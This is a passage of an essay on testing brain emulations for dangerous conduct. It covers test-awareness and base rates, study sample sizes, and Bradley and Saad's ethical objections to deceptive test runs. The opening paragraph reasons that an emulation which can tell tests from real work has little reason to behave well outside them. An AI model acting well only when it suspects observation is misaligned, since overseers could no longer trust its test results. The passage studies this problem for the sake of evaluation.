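Suspicion matters less if the emulation is equally suspicious at work. Suppose it knows that its operator runs 3,000 tests for every real job. It could then conclude at any moment that it is almost certainly in a test, and behave well in both settings, so the tests would be a good guide to its conduct at work. A test becomes less reliable when the emulation can tell it apart from real work, an ability that the AUC measures. But if the operator ran 3,000 tests and then used the emulation ten million times, the chance that any given situation was a test would be only 0.03 per cent. An emulation that knew this would have little reason to behave well for fear of being tested.

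### Checking markers against test runs

Test runs could also show whether heart rate or the brain's response to errors still predicts conduct after emulation. Researchers would put every donor's emulation through the same situations, record the share of runs in which it did harm, and compare that share with the donor's readings from before the scan. They could test new predictors the same way on new donors.

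The number of donors needed depends on the strength of the correlation r. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent threshold, a good approximation is:

donors = (2.80 / artanh r)² + 3

Here artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, and artanh r is almost equal to r when r is small. Detecting a correlation of 0.20 requires about 194 donors. Running more copies of the same donors can't reduce this number, but too few runs per donor can increase it, because each donor's recorded conduct then varies more by chance. In the following example, emulations do harm in 5 per cent of runs on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between donors.

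| Runs per donor | Reliability of the conduct record | Correlation that researchers would observe | Donors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 1,210 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 295 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.195 | 204 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.20 | 194 |

A study needs far more donors if the harm is rare. Suppose that an emulation does serious harm only if an underlying tendency passes some threshold, and that this tendency correlates 0.20 with the marker. Researchers would need about 570 donors if 10 per cent of emulations passed the threshold, and about 2,700 if only 1 per cent did. Even the larger study would include only about 27 dangerous emulations.

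Such studies could also show whether a marker's association with misconduct reverses when the misconduct requires months of concealment. Researchers could run emulations of the same donors in that setting and in a more ordinary one, then compare the marker's slopes.

Researchers would still have to watch for markers that predict only whether an emulation recognises a test. Emulations of trusting people might do more harm in the tests simply because they suspected a test less often and so were less guarded. A marker of trust would then appear to predict danger. Researchers could check for this by repeating the analysis using only runs in which the emulation's brain activity showed no sign of suspicion.

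### The moral objection

If an emulation is a person, each test run may create someone, deceive them and end their life. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) develops this objection through an imagined emulation, Emma. A company, OpenMind, builds her from scans of thousands of volunteers and secretly places her in virtual situations that tempt her to act against humanity, sometimes making her believe she has escaped. When she chooses badly, engineers erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. They also subject her to exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values survive.

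Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which the company probably wrongs Emma. Three of these apply directly to test runs:

- The company creates her for its own purposes, while foreseeing that it will harm her for reasons that have little to do with her own good.
- It deceives her on an enormous scale, again not for her benefit.
- It destroys many distinct persons, because it routinely deletes copies.

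They reject the argument that deletion is self-defence, because many of the deleted copies pose no immediate threat and the company created any danger they do pose.

Doubt about whether emulations are conscious does not remove the objection. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1 per cent probability to Emma having interests comparable to a human's, and that even 1 per cent would be enough to require a justification. For the donor's emulation, that would mean a 1 in 100 chance that 3,000 test runs had created and ended 3,000 lives.

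Bradley and Saad argue against the reply that the company could compensate each copy with enough pleasure to make its life good overall. They say companies probably wouldn't pay for this, just as many shoppers choose cheaper meat over meat from animals that had better lives. They also argue that a benefit does not cancel a wrong. Somebody who steals 1,000 dollars from a colleague can't excuse the theft by having once helped her get a raise. And a pleasant life for one copy doesn't compensate another copy that suffered.

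A company could also argue that not testing would be worse, because an untested emulation might kill many people or a less careful competitor might develop an emulation first. Bradley and Saad reply that people have often used such arguments to justify atrocities against outsiders. They add that every company can make the argument about competitors, and that by making it, companies help create the race they describe. They leave open whether testing could be justified, but say the company would have to meet a high standard. The argument from public safety seems much stronger to me than the argument from competition, but only for tests that would affect the decision whether to use the emulation.

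Saving every copy instead of deleting it would avoid immediate destruction. Bradley and Saad object that this reduces wrongful destruction by multiplying wrongful creation, and that the saved copies might still be destroyed later. The objection to deletion is weaker for a one-day run if the donor would regard deletion as losing a day's memories. Deleting a copy after five years would be much harder to see that way.

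Consent is a more promising reply for the donor than for Emma. Bradley and Saad point out that Emma can't consent to the process that makes her capable of consenting, and that nobody can give informed consent while being thoroughly deceived. The donor exists before his emulation, so he could agree in advance to staged situations without knowing which ones they would be, as patients in a drug trial agree that they may receive a placebo. Every copy would remember agreeing. But a copy might change its mind during a test and be unable to withdraw, because it would not know it was being tested.

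Telling the donor about the tests would also make his emulation more suspicious, but the results could still be valid if it is equally suspicious at work. Disclosing that tests exist may therefore distort the results less than it first appears. Engineers could reduce the remaining harm by keeping runs short, using scripted characters rather than other emulations as victims, and stopping a series as soon as they had enough results to make the decision. Tests that involve grief, betrayal or years of isolation would be the hardest to defend, but they may be the only way to learn how the emulation behaves under such conditions.
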